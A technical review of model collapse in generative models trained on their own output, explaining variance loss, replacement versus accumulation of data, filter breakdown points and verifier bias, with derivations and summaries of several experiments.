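# Filtering and outside reward signals as safeguards when AI models train on their own output

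## How training on a model's own output distorts it

Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn the statistical patterns in text, images or other data and produce new examples of the same kind. Developers increasingly train them on synthetic data, meaning examples produced by a model. Real data, such as human text, photographs and measurements, comes from outside this process. In a self-training loop, each model's output helps train its successor.

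Each round of the loop has three steps. The current model generates a batch of outputs, say ten candidate solutions for each of ten thousand mathematics problems. The developer keeps all of them or only some. The next version then trains on the kept ones, perhaps with older data mixed in, and generates the batch for the following round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data of round $t$ as a mixture,

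$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ that of the current model's output, and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives two reasons developers train models on their own output. The supply of high-quality human text may be approaching its practical limits, and training a model for long chains of reasoning or multi-step tasks requires explicit feedback and checked solutions, which ordinary web text rarely contains. Some of the results have been very good, including in olympiad-level geometry. Developers can also train on model output unintentionally, when it ends up on the web and the next crawl collects it.

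### Variety, errors and skew

The simplest distortion is a loss of variety. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and one value has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs will miss that value about 37% of the time. If it does, the next model, trained on that sample, gives the value a probability of zero, and it can never return. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that eventually only one value remains, and that each value's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data.

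Errors also accumulate because real models reproduce their training data imperfectly. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two humps, or the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Larger samples fix neither problem, and the next model learns the inherited errors along with the facts. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates truncation, one of four sources of error in training and sampling image-type generators. In that study, truncation alone makes the output drift progressively away from the real distribution, even though every round mixes in fresh real samples.

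The remaining distortion is the growth of an existing skew. Developers often generate text at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates output on the most likely words. Common phrasings then make up a larger share of each new training set, and Xie and Hu describe the resulting output as increasingly template-like. Social biases can grow in the same way. Li and colleagues report an example from their unfinished work, without giving figures. They repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, and it accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses stayed the same.

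### A worked example of shrinking variety

Take a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, discard the numbers, draw $n$ more from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean $\bar{x}$. That mean always sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, by an exact amount:

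$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2 .$$

On average the first term on the right is $n\sigma^2$. The second is $n$ times the variance of a sample mean, which is $\sigma^2/n$, so it comes to $\sigma^2$. Their difference is $(n-1)\sigma^2$, and dividing by $n$ gives an expected variance of $\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma^2$. The next round starts from this smaller value and loses the same fraction again, so after $t$ rounds the expected variance is $\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t\sigma^2$. Starting from a variance of 1:

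| Sample size per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Each fitted mean differs slightly from the previous one, so the centre of the distribution wanders. Its expected squared distance from the true mean exactly equals the variance lost. With a starting variance of 1 and samples of ten, after ten rounds the variance is 0.35 and the expected squared distance is 0.65.

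The factor $(n-1)/n$ comes from this particular estimator and doesn't explain the whole effect. Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, but the expected standard deviation still shrinks (by a little under 3% a round for samples of ten). Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for a fixed sample size. The expected variance can still stay constant because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. The product of many such factors nearly always shrinks toward zero, but a few very rare runs with enormous variance keep the average from falling.

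Sample size matters more than the choice of estimator. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance goes to zero if and only if the sum of $1/M_i$ over all rounds is infinite, where $M_i$ is the sample size in round $i$. Growing the sample in proportion to the round number is therefore too slow to prevent this, but growing it in proportion to the square of the round number is enough.

### Replacing old data or accumulating it

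The result in the worked example depends on discarding the old numbers. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) contrasts this replacement scheme with two others. One keeps the original real data and every batch of synthetic data in the training set, and the other uses each model's output only to supplement the real data.

Early concern came from experiments in which model output replaced the original training data. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it predict continuations of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. The first fine-tuned model scored 34, down from 115 before fine-tuning. Later generations, trained on no original text, got worse, and by generation nine a prompt about medieval church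 towers yielded a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. Penalising repetition doubled the perplexity. In a second set of runs, which kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor. Those runs also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the smaller decline may not be due to the retained text alone. The theorem about vanishing variance also assumes full replacement. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrected a wrong symbol in the journal version's statement of this assumption, to specify that the mathematical models use data from the newest model only.

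Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then compared the two schemes directly. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and generated a new set of equal size from each model. When the new stories replaced the old, test error rose with each round, and it rose faster at low temperature. When the new stories were added to the old, error stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also enlarges the training set, they tested replacement with an equally large synthetic set, and error still rose, but more slowly. Results were similar for a model that generates molecular shapes. With face images, however, error rose slowly even under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the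 language experiment was also synthetic, though it came from outside the loop.

Their mathematical account uses linear regression, with $T$ data points per round, $d$ input dimensions and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds the expected test error is

$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

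Under accumulation, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise enters the squared error with weight $1/i^2$. The sum of these weights stays bounded however many rounds are run. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its first-round value under replacement and about 1.6 times that value under accumulation.

The same thing happens to the normal distribution. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that if the data from every round are pooled, the expected variance never falls below $1-2/n_r$ of its true value, where $n_r$ is the number of real points at the start. With ten real points, that floor is 0.8. If each round's sample of ten instead replaces the previous one, the expected variance falls to 0.005 of its true value after fifty rounds.

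If no further real data arrives, the pooled estimate still settles on the wrong value and stays there. Fresh real data pulls it back, because real samples scatter around the truth while synthetic ones scatter around the last model's estimate. According to Turgeman and Tirer, the estimates converge on the true distribution if and only if the real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's weight in the pool, sums to infinity over all rounds. With batches of constant size, the weight falls roughly as $1/t$, which sums to infinity, so any fixed real share is enough, even 1%. A real share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ also meets the condition, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.

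### Corrections since 2024, and the dispute over the word

Accumulating data does not always prevent this distortion. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies estimating a mean when each new batch mixes real and synthetic points that the learner cannot tell apart. Up to a synthetic share of one half, the squared error falls as $1/t$, the best possible rate. Above one half, it falls as $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the synthetic share. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds in the first case, and about 100,000 times as many when 90% of the new data is synthetic. If all the new data is synthetic, pooling everything leads to an error 64% higher than using only the first real batch.

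Results for classification are worse still. Amin and colleagues show that even when the task is just to find a cut-off point on a line, always choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the accumulated data can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic, because most of the new labels repeat the last model's mistakes wherever it was wrong. They also construct algorithms that keep learning at any level of contamination, but they set no limit on the computation required. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation can fail more generally. For some families of distributions, a first fit to $n$ real points is good, but a second fit, after adding $n$ synthetic points, has a substantial chance of being badly wrong. These families are contrived, with a shape chosen to suit $n$, so they rule out a universal guarantee but are weak evidence of trouble in practice.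 *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) sums up the current position fairly: stability depends on the quality of the first model, the retained share of real data and the growth of the sample, and accumulation also needs regularity conditions.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic jump, any increase at all, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the output: variance going to zero, clusters of the data vanishing or blending together, rare cases vanishing, or samples appearing that the real distribution could not have produced. The last is a change in how fast error falls as the amount of data grows. In one experiment with a generator of face images, the error doubled by the fifth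 round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped rising.

Some papers define collapse differently. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses "total collapse" only for a model that ends up producing a single token. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with what the same amount of real data would have given. Pure accumulation fails this much harder test. In the mean-estimation problem, 100 rounds of real data reduce the error to 0.01 times its starting value, while one real round followed by 99 synthetic rounds raises it to about 1.6 times that value. The broad definition, a loss of accuracy or variety over rounds of training on synthetic data, is adequate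 for general discussion, but any claim that collapse happens or is avoided needs to state which definition it uses.

Schaeffer and colleagues think runaway error is unlikely because developers do not delete the old internet after each training run, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real and continuing problem. (Two of the four also worked on the 2024 accumulation paper.) They calculate that in the simplest model, where only chance omissions do damage, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the data. For web-scale text, that would mean trillions of rounds. This result is reassuring about sampling noise, but it leaves out systematic errors, which do not shrink as the sample grows. Xie and Hu, by contrast, still describe collapse as inevitable without real data and as generally considered irreversible. The second claim seems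 too strong for any developer who has kept the original data and can train on it again.

### Discarding, repairing and rewarding

Mixing in real data limits the damage, but developers usually also want the next model to be better than the last. To achieve this, they have to treat good and bad samples differently, and the most direct way is to discard the bad ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model generates answers, an acceptance test such as a correctness check marks each one pass or fail, and ordinary training continues on only the answers that pass.

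A developer can also repair samples, changing the faulty parts and keeping the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues find that the proof of stability for one such proposal, data editing, holds only if the number of edits falls by at least a fixed proportion every round. In a test with GPT-2, the number fell only slightly.

Rewards leave the samples unchanged but affect how the model trains on them. Each output gets a score, and training makes outputs that score above a baseline more likely and those below it less likely, without giving the model a correct answer to copy. When the score comes from a mechanical check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

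In all three cases, something has to judge the samples. If the model being trained does this, its own mistakes carry into the next round. An outside judgement, such as the result of running the generated code, can add information the model lacks. Li and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only while it receives such information.

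## How accurate a filter has to be

A filter lets some wrong samples through and discards some correct ones. How many of these mistakes one round of training can tolerate depends on how often the generator, the model that produces the samples, is wrong. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact limit for a simple case and then tests filters of different quality on two larger tasks.

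### The breakdown point

In their setting the questions are genuine and a model supplies the answers. Let $p$ be the generator's error rate, $\phi$ the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, and $\psi$ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Out of $N$ answers, $(1-p)N$ are correct and $pN$ are wrong. After filtering, $\phi(1-p)N$ correct answers and $\psi pN$ wrong ones remain. The correct ones outnumber the wrong ones when

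$$\phi(1-p)>\psi p \;\iff\; \phi>p(\phi+\psi)\;\iff\; p<\frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi}=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

The last expression is the filter's breakdown point, the generator error rate above which the filter no longer leaves usable training data.

If a generator is wrong 70% of the time, 1,000 answers include 300 correct ones. A filter with $\phi=0.90$ and $\psi=0.30$ keeps 270 correct answers and 210 wrong ones. Its breakdown point is 0.75, which is above the error rate of 0.70, so the filter succeeds. If $\psi$ rises to 0.45, the filter still keeps 270 correct answers but now keeps 315 wrong ones. Its breakdown point falls to 0.67, so it fails even though it discards more than half of the wrong answers.

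Training on every answer means $\phi=\psi=1$, which gives a breakdown point of one half. Discarding answers at random gives the same value. A filter that never accepts a wrong answer has a breakdown point of 1, so it works with any generator that is sometimes right. The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of $\phi$ to $\psi$. A filter that keeps 9% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same breakdown point as one that keeps 90% and 30%, but with the first filter the developer has to generate ten times as many answers to fill the same training set.

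The required ratio climbs steeply as the task gets harder for the generator:

| Generator's error rate | Required ratio $\phi/\psi$ | Highest tolerable $\psi$ if $\phi=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | above 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | above 2.3 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | above 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | above 99 | 0.009 |

If the filter is itself a model, the breakdown point depends on both its accuracy and how often it repeats the generator's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers and the filter keeps a sample whenever its own answer agrees with the generator's, so a wrong answer gets through only when both models make the same mistake. If the filter is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, then $\phi=0.75$, $\psi=0.25$, and the breakdown point is 0.75. If instead the generator is wrong 40% of the time and the filter, still 75% accurate overall, repeats half of those mistakes,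 then $\phi$ is 0.92, $\psi$ is 0.50, and the breakdown point drops to 0.65.

### What the theorem assumes

Feng and colleagues prove that the new model's accuracy approaches 100% below the breakdown point and 0% above it, where the model learns the two classes the wrong way round. (Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, which may itself be wrong on ambiguous cases.) The jump is abrupt because wrong labels cancel correct ones in training, so with unlimited data the model learns from whichever kind is in the majority.

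The proof requires two classes, a linear classifier, unlimited synthetic data, and a filter that keeps or rejects each sample independently of the others. The version above also assumes that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the same for both classes. Most uses of language models meet few of these conditions.

With only two classes, all wrong answers to a question are the same, but wrong answers to an open-ended question may differ, so the correct answer can be the most common even when most answers are wrong. The condition concerns totals, so a filter can also meet it when the most common answer to some questions is wrong. If a generator always gets 90 easy questions right and 10 hard ones wrong, a filter with $\phi=0.90$ and $\psi=0.30$ keeps 81 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, but every answer it keeps to a hard question is wrong.

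When data is limited, accuracy falls gradually around the breakdown point instead of dropping from 100% to 0%. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a similar classifier when the number of samples is only moderately larger than the number of input dimensions. The breakdown point is the same, but accuracy there is 50%, the level of random guessing. In the paper's example, a filter keeps 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, so the breakdown point is a generator error rate of 0.73. A generator with an error rate just under 0.73 would yield a model only slightly better than random guessing, so a developer with limited data needs a generator whose error rate is well below the breakdown point.

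They also let the generator produce the inputs, not just the labels. A generator that has learned from few real samples gets the variation in the inputs wrong, and a filter that checks only labels can't correct this, so accuracy suffers even when the labels are perfect. In one of their experiments, language models of two sizes generated questions and answers about safety. After the same filter had checked both sets, the output of the larger model (Llama-3.1-8B) gave the bigger improvement.

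In another experiment, El Firdoussi and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon 2-11B, a chat model, on 5,000 human-made examples of safer and less safe responses, plus up to 35,000 synthetic ones. They swapped the two labels in 10% or 50% of the synthetic examples. With a filter that kept 90% of the correct examples and 20% of the swapped ones, the model's safety score rose steadily as they added synthetic data. With a filter that kept half of each, the score fell significantly, and synthetic data helped only in very large amounts. The second filter is equivalent to random selection, so the experiment shows that a good filter beats a random one but provides little evidence about filters in between.

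Feng and colleagues simulated a linear filter whose boundary was tilted 15 degrees away from the true one. Models trained on about 10,000 of the samples it kept did better than models trained on more, which the theorem does not predict. The likely reason is that every kept label agrees with the filter's boundary, so models learn the tilt when the training set is large enough that noise no longer hides it. With an exact filter, more data always helped, and the results matched those from real data.

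### Eigenvalues: recognising answers the model already has

The first of the two larger tasks was to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5×5 symmetric matrix, numbers that an ordinary program can compute. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 solved examples. They counted an answer as correct if its total error was at most 1% of the total size of the true values.

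The model's first answer was correct 20.2% of the time. It then produced 50 candidates for each matrix through beam search, which follows the most probable partial answers in parallel. At least one of the 50 was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, slightly below the first answer. The model could therefore produce a correct answer for about three times as many matrices as it normally solved, but its own probabilities did not identify those answers.

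Next, they generated up to ten million first answers and trained new models from scratch on filtered versions of them. An exact filter kept only the correct answers. Other filters kept all the correct answers and a fixed random share of the wrong ones. The researchers could set the breakdown point anywhere between 0.5 and 1 by changing that share. Without a filter, even a model trained on ten million samples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, did worse than the generator. With the exact filter, accuracy nearly doubled. At every data size, models were more accurate when the filter's breakdown point was higher.

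With ten million samples, the new model overtook its generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues generated the data from first answers, which have an error rate of 79.8% at the 1% tolerance in their accuracy table. The error rates at the table's other tolerances, 33.1% at 2% and 97.6% at 0.5%, don't match the breakdown point either. These figures contradict their claim that the breakdown point is close to the generator's error rate and reflects the transition in their theorem.

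The gap is large. A breakdown point of 0.65 corresponds to keeping about 54% of the wrong answers. Out of 1,000 first answers, the filter would pass 202 correct ones and about 430 wrong ones, so the new model matched its generator even though two thirds of its training set was wrong. In a two-class problem, training on that mixture would make the model fail. It didn't here, probably in part because "wrong" includes many near misses. The share of correct first answers rises from 20.2% to 66.9% when the tolerance goes from 1% to 2%, so nearly half of all answers were off by between 1% and 2%, and a model still learns roughly the right thing from them. The theorem also concerns a collapse to zero accuracy, which is different from the point where the new model overtakes its generator. The experiment supports using the breakdown point to rank filters, but not to decide whether a filter is accurate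 enough.

The value of filtered data also depends on which model trains on it. In a further test with a million samples, scored at the 2% tolerance, Feng and colleagues used the best of 50 candidates for each matrix. A model trained from scratch on this data reached 84.0%, compared with the generator's 66%. Further training on the same data raised the generator itself only to 74.1% and lowered a stronger model from 93% to 87.3%. The selected data was better than the generator's usual output, but not good enough to improve the stronger model.

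### News summaries: a stronger model that selected no better than chance

The second task, summarising news articles, has no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. The fine-tuned model then summarised every article. They scored each summary by Rouge-1, which measures how many words it shares with the professional one, and trained new copies of Llama-2 on the highest-scoring 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the output.

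The experiment compared three ways of choosing the best summaries, with random selection as the baseline. The first, called the oracle, kept the summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores. The second kept those to which a fine-tuned Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries than the generator, gave the highest probability. The third kept those to which the generator itself gave the highest probability.

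Models trained on randomly selected data did worse than the generator when given the same amount of data, and nearly matched it when given more. Selection by the oracle worked best throughout. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, while selection by the generator itself produced models better than the generator.

Llama-3 is the better writer, but surprisingly it was not the better filter for Llama-2's output. Feng and colleagues note that the breakdown point also depends on how the filter's judgements relate to the generator's, and Llama-3 has less in common with Llama-2 than Llama-2 itself does. The measured breakdown points ranked the filters in the same order as the results. However, this describes the outcome more than it explains it, since in the linear theory a filter identical to the generator would accept everything and be useless.

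Their other, more concrete explanation is that selection here chose articles as well as summaries, from a pool eight times larger than the generator's training set, and that the generator's own probabilities favoured pairs that were easy to learn. New articles cannot account for the whole gain, because random selection drew on the same pool and did not beat the generator. The new models also trained with a different learning rate from the generator's, which makes comparisons with the generator less reliable but does not affect comparisons between filters.

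In the oracle's best-known result, a model trained on the top 12.5% of machine-written summaries beat one trained on all 307,000 human-written ones. But the oracle chose that 12.5% by comparing every machine summary with the human summary of the same article, so it used all the human summaries, eight times as many as the generator was trained on. The result suggests that machine text close to a human original may be easier to learn from than the original, but it doesn't show that a developer could have done without the human summaries. Llama-3 was also trained on the full human set, but it was not a useful filter.

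Because a summary is never simply right or wrong, Feng and colleagues had to extend $\phi$ and $\psi$ to scores between 0 and 1. With $s$ as the score and $q=1$ for a kept sample, they define

$$\phi=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q\,s]}{1-p},\qquad \psi=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-s)]}{p},\qquad p=1-\mathbb{E}[s].$$

Substituting these into the original condition, $\phi(1-p)>\psi p$, gives $\mathbb{E}[qs]>\mathbb{E}[q(1-s)]$, which means the kept samples must average more than half of the maximum score. This threshold has little meaning for Rouge-1, since even Llama-3 averaged 34.5 out of 100 after fine-tuning on the full collection. Here too, the breakdown point is useful for comparing filters but not for deciding whether one is good enough. Measuring it also requires reference answers, but a sample of them is enough, and the developer can do it before paying for training.

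### When the model has no correct answer to keep

A filter can only keep what the model produces, so if the model never solves a problem, even a perfectly accurate filter leaves that problem out of the training set. In the theory Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) present in *Escaping Collapse*, adding an outside source of answers can fill this gap even if that source is very bad.

In each round of their procedure, the model answers every question $k$ times, and an exact check keeps a correct answer if there is one. The questions without a correct answer go to an outside labeller, such as a person, who answers each of them once. At least a fraction $\beta$ of these answers must be correct, but nobody checks which. All of them enter the training set with a fixed total weight $\alpha$, along with the model's own correct answers, and the next model trains on the accumulated data. To bring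 the final error rate down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to run

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1$$

rounds, with $k\ge(2\log T+\log|P|)/\beta$ attempts at each of the $|P|$ questions. This succeeds with probability at least $1-1/T$. If only one outside answer in ten is correct and the target error is 5%, then with $\alpha=0.05$ the bound comes to 58 rounds, and for 7,000 questions to about 170 attempts per question in each round.

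The procedure works because the unsolved set shrinks. Each call to the labeller adds correct answers for at least a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining questions to the training data. The next model sometimes gives those answers, and the exact check finds them among the $k$ attempts. After that, correct copies accumulate and the wrong answers gain no further weight.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the check makes no errors and that the model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data for every question. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption has the odd consequence of allowing the weight on the outside answers to be arbitrarily close to zero. The labeller must also maintain its success rate on the remaining questions, which will be the hardest.

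They also describe a much simpler method that is just as fast in theory. If the exact check worked on the labeller's answers, a developer could keep sending back the unsolved questions until nearly all had correct answers, and then train a model once. They argue against this method on the grounds that human answers are harder to check automatically, and that a person's success rate would fall sharply once the easy questions were gone, whereas an improving model gives people better drafts to correct. This argument is plausible, but it supports the assumption and is not part of the proof.

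The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on school math problems (GSM8K) and short Python exercises (MBPP). Each iterative method ran for five rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K test problems solved | MBPP test problems solved | MBPP training problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% | 69.8% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% | 99.7% |
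| Own output, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Own correct output only | 37.1% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Own correct output, plus weak answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% | 84.0% |
| Own correct output, plus weak answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% | 74.9% |

With filtering alone, scores on both test sets rose substantially instead of falling, and on the mathematics problems filtering matched training on human-written solutions. But as the last column shows, filtering only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. After five rounds, it solved 62.6% of the Python training problems on a single try, up from 22.7%, while the share it could solve at least once in 32 tries stayed at about 69%. Adding the weak answers did help it solve new problems, at least on the training set. On the Python test set, the differences between the filtered methods were too small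 to show which was best, which Amin and colleagues attribute to having so few training problems.

The labeller in these experiments was the original Gemma model, sampled again, with more attempts per problem when there were fewer problems to answer. Its answers were then checked against an answer key, the only information from outside the model, and a problem received correct answers whenever the model had produced any. In the mathematics experiment, this labelling took 56,000 extra samples per round, as many as the ordinary sampling step. Some of the advantage over plain filtering may therefore come from doubling the number of attempts.

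### When an exact filter has little to offer

Even a filter that never misjudges a sample can fail to improve the model. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show why with linear regression. A model with $d$ coefficients, fitted to $n$ real samples, generates $m$ synthetic responses with random noise of scale $\tau$. The filter compares each response with the true regression value and accepts it if the difference is within a tolerance $\delta$. The developer then refits the model on the accepted samples.

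Without the filter, the new model's excess error is of the order $d/n+d\tau^2/m$. More synthetic data shrinks the second term, but the first is the generator's own error and stays however large $m$ becomes. With the filter, the inherited part becomes

$$\frac{d}{n}\times\min\!\left(1,\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)^4\right),$$

up to constant factors. Once the tolerance is below the noise scale, halving it cuts the inherited error about sixteenfold. If the tolerance is larger than the noise, the filter brings no such reduction.

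A sample's total error is the model's own mistake plus the noise, and the filter accepts the sample when the two nearly cancel. With plenty of noise, some samples pass because the noise happened to correct the model's mistake, and the refitted model learns these corrections. Too much noise, however, raises the error. With very little noise, a strict filter accepts only questions the model already got right, from which it learns almost nothing new. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to a language model's sampling temperature. By that analogy, a developer who generates at a very low temperature and then filters strictly would gain little.

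A stricter tolerance also leaves fewer samples, and these may be concentrated on questions the model handles well. This drawback is clearest when the developer updates only some of the coefficients, as in forms of fine-tuning designed to save compute. The errors in the frozen coefficients remain, and the developer has to estimate the others around them from fewer samples as the tolerance tightens. In that case, when the noise is larger than the model's typical error, tightening the tolerance first lowers the new model's error and then raises it. If the developer updates all the coefficients at the same noise level, tightening keeps helping as long as enough samples pass.

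Sheen and Zhou tested this on real sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They fitted a linear model to 2,048 rated pairs, generated 32,000 noisy ratings for other pairs, and kept those within a set tolerance of the human rating. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance, whether they updated all the coefficients or half of them. It was also lowest at an intermediate noise level. When they instead kept generating until 3,048 samples had passed, so that a stricter filter no longer meant less data, a tight tolerance with moderate noise did best. Much of the harm from a strict filter therefore came from having too few samples, which a developer can fix by generating more.

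## Where repeated filtering leads

A filter with a high enough breakdown point can improve a model in one round and still lead it to a wrong result over many rounds, because the filter makes the same errors each time. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They start with linear regression, where they can derive exactly where the model ends up, and then look for the same pattern in image and text models.

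### A verifier that is slightly wrong

In their setting, a response $y$ depends on inputs $x$ through $p$ unknown coefficients $\theta^\star$, plus random noise:

$$y=x^\top\theta^\star+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The developer estimates the coefficients from $n_0$ real samples and uses the estimate to generate new responses. A verifier accepts or rejects each response, and the developer refits the coefficients using only the accepted ones. Later rounds start from the newest estimate and do not use the real samples again.

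The verifier's judgements depend on a set of coefficients $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a response when

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c ,$$

that is, when the response lies close enough to the value that $\theta_c$ predicts. The radius $r$ sets the verifier's selectivity (a smaller $r$ is stricter), and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the true coefficients. Yi and colleagues assume that this distance is at most $r$, so the verifier can be wrong but not wildly wrong. It gives only yes-or-no answers, and nobody has to know $\theta_c$ or $r$. This is a reasonable picture of human reviewers, who can often tell that an answer looks wrong without being able to state the rule they are applying.

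### When one round helps

With a single coefficient, the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from generated values, and the filter keeps only the values inside an interval. The knowledge centre is the middle of that interval. After one round, the expected squared error in units of $\sigma^2$ is approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac{m_2}{n_1}}_{\text{synthetic variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{m_2^2}{n_0}}_{\text{verification variance}}+\underbrace{m_1^2+\frac{m_1m_3}{n_0}}_{\text{verification bias}},$$

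where $n_1$ is the number of accepted samples. To get $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, take standard normal noise around the true value and cut it off at the ends of the filter's interval. They are the mean, variance and third central moment of what remains.

The synthetic variance comes from the random scatter of the generated samples, and the developer can make it as small as they like by generating more. The verification variance is the scatter in the first estimate that remains after filtering. This scatter contributed $1/n_0$ before filtering, and the filter reduces it because $m_2$ is always below 1. The verification bias is the systematic shift towards the knowledge centre. It is zero if the centre is the truth, and otherwise no amount of synthetic data removes it. One round therefore helps when it reduces the variance by more than the bias it introduces.

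An unbiased filter that accepts values within one standard deviation of the truth has $m_2=0.29$. With plenty of synthetic data, it reduces the squared error from $1/n_0$ to about $0.085/n_0$, as if the developer had collected nearly twelve times as many real samples. A looser filter, with a tolerance of 1.8 standard deviations and a centre that is off by 0.2, can help or harm depending on how much real data the developer has. With 100 real samples, one round lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0086, but with 1,000 it raises the error from 0.0010 to 0.0043. This filter reduces the error only when the developer has fewer than about 140 real samples.

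Yi and colleagues simulated one round of retraining with eight coefficients, 100 real samples and 800 synthetic ones. The results closely matched the formula. Retraining beat the original estimate when the verifier's bias was small and did worse when the bias was large.

### Why many rounds end at the knowledge centre

If the current estimate is below the knowledge centre, the filter rejects more of the low generated values than of the high ones. The accepted values then average higher than the estimate, so refitting moves it up. If the estimate is above the centre, refitting moves it down. The filter rejects low and high values equally only when the estimate is at the centre, so the estimate settles there. The true value affects this movement only through the real data used for the first estimate.

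Formally, each round has the form

$$\hat\theta^{k+1}=T(\hat\theta^k)+\eta_{k+1},$$

where $T$ gives the average of the values the filter would accept and $\eta$ is sampling noise, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to the number of accepted samples. The slope of $T$ equals the share of the noise's variance that survives the filter. Cutting off both tails of a normal distribution always reduces its variance, so the slope stays below 1. A map with this property is a contraction: it brings any two starting points closer together, and repeating it leads them all to the same place.

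Their formula for the slope gives the following values for estimates near the centre. Estimates further away close the gap faster.

| Filter's tolerance, in standard deviations | Share of samples accepted at the centre | Distance to the centre left after one round | Rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 29% | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 77% | 3 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97% | 26 |

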